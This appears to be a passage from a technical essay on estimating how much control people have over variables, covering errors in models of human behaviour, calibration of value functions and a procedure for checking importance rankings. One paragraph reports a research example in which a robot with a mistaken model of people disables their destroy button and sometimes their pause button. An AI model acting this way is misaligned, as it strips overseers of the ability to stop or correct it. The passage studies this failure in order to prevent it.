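Failed attempts are much more informative than no attempts. If 300 people had tried to turn the valve and all had failed, we could be 95 per cent confident that the probability of success is below about 1 per cent. The valve's importance would then be below 0.0005. An estimator should therefore report the number of attempts with each value, and give a range instead of a single number when there were no attempts.

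### A wrong model of the person

Goal-based measures depend on how people would act to pursue each goal. The 0.52 in the opening example was an error, but it would be correct if the person found the app so confusing that they got the temperature they wanted only 52 per cent of the time. The heating's importance would then be 0.018, but a model that assumes everyone can use the app would give 0.36. Someone relying on that model would also overlook that a simpler app could give this person most of the control they lack.

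Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best number of options shows how much power a person can lose when the model of them is wrong. The menu of 19 options calculated earlier gives 2.40 bits of power to a person whose choices have a reliability of β = 3. If the person's β is actually 1, they get the right option from that menu 13 per cent of the time and have −1.61 bits of power. Their best menu has two options, which gives them a 73 per cent chance of getting the right one and 0.10 bits of power.

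Errors in a robot's model of people can also lead it to disable their controls. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, people have one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot assumes a fixed probability that they will press each. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if the assumed probability of people pressing either button is too high, or if its help adds too much to their power. A robot that overestimates how often people would pause it could therefore remove their ability to do so.

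Heitzig and Potham's worry about wishful thinking applies particularly to the model of human behaviour. They suggest that the robot should not fully maximise its measure, because some actions only seem to empower people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate. The direct test is to give people goals, watch them try, and compare their success rates with the model's predictions for each control separately. With 100 attempts per goal, the standard error of each success rate is at most 0.05.

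### How large are the errors in practice?

In a small world, one can test every goal from every starting point. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) does this for agents trained in an open 8-by-8 grid. No two squares are more than 14 steps apart and the agents had 16 steps, so the best policy reaches every goal from every square. The trained agents succeeded 44 per cent of the time on average, and twenty training runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Training more often on the harder goals at the edge of the grid raised the average only to 46 per cent.

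The average also does not show which goals fail. Dash proposes a quick check for each goal, which measures the share of neighbouring squares from which the agent steps straight into it. If that share is zero, no attempt from elsewhere can succeed, since every route passes through a neighbour. Flagging goals with a share of 0.5 or less found 93 per cent of the goals with low success, and 92 per cent of the flagged goals had low success. The check misses some failures in which the agent gets stuck or goes round in circles far from the goal. If such failures occur mostly in goals that depend on one variable, that variable will seem unimportant even though all of those goals are attainable in the environment.

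A predictor is calibrated if, for example, goals with a predicted probability of 0.7 succeed about 70 per cent of the time. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proves that learning a policy's value function is equivalent to learning a calibrated predictor of its eventual success. The proof uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. This score is lowest when the prediction equals the true value, so it can be used to check a learned value function.

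A function can pass a calibration test and still get the importance of a variable wrong. Suppose half of all people control their heating, and temperature goals succeed with probability 0.9 for them and 0.5 for everyone else. A function that returns 0.7 for everyone is calibrated, because 70 per cent of all attempts succeed, but it gives control of the heating no importance. Its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the correct values, and that difference is easy to overlook. Testing calibration separately for people with and without control reveals the error.

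Attempts take time, so it makes sense to choose them carefully. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) starts from a learned value function, picks states one after another, runs the policy from each and uses the results to correct the function. It checks only whether the function correctly predicts that the policy will reach the target safely, so it could detect a locked door but not an error that changes a value from 0.9 to 0.52. If nobody can run the policy, *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses single recorded steps set aside for calibration. Its set-up includes the ratio between how often the policy of interest would take an action and how often people in the records took it. This ratio is undefined for an action that nobody took, such as turning the gas valve.

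None of these studies measures how often an estimator ranks variables in the wrong order. Success rates and calibration are related, but measuring ranking errors requires removing control over each variable and comparing the estimated loss with the true loss.

### Checking a ranking of variables

The errors above suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to report which variables matter to people:

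1. Start with exact small cases. Build a world with the same kinds of variables but few enough states for backward induction, and compare the estimated order of importance with the exact one. For empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm until the possible error was below 10⁻⁸ nats and checked 150 results with a second program. The small world should include an unattainable goal, a random outcome and an unused option, since each exposes a different error.
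2. Test held-out goals. Leave whole groups of goals out of training, such as everything to do with the wall, because a random selection mostly tests goals that lie between familiar ones. Then have the agent or person attempt them, and compare success rates with predictions. Twenty-five attempts at a goal with a true probability of 0.9 give a standard error of 0.06, which is enough to catch an estimate of 0.52.
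3. Remove control over one variable at a time, keeping the goals and everything else the same. Record what the variable does afterwards, because heating that jams on warm affects people differently from heating that varies at random. Include a dummy switch that no goal depends on. Its true importance is zero, so whatever the estimator reports for it shows how large the errors are. Removing pairs of controls as well will show whether one can substitute for the other.
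4. Repeat the calculation with several goal families and weights. In the house, the faulty estimate of 0.52 raises the weight that the temperature goals need for the heating to come first from half to over 95 per cent. A variable that comes last under almost every set of weights may therefore have a badly estimated value, and deserves another round of attempts.
5. Put intervals on the ranking as well as on the values. In the house, 25 attempts with and 25 without each control put the heating ahead by 0.32, with a standard error of 0.11. If the temperature goals had a weight of 0.55 and the wall goals 0.45, the gap would be only 0.04, and it would take about 430 attempts of each kind to make it twice its standard error. Training the estimator again with different seeds shows how much the order depends on chance. If 20 runs agree, the order could still differ in up to 14 per cent of further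 runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Runs that share the same features and records also share their gaps, so their agreement can't show that a variable is missing. When the intervals overlap, the variables should be reported as tied.
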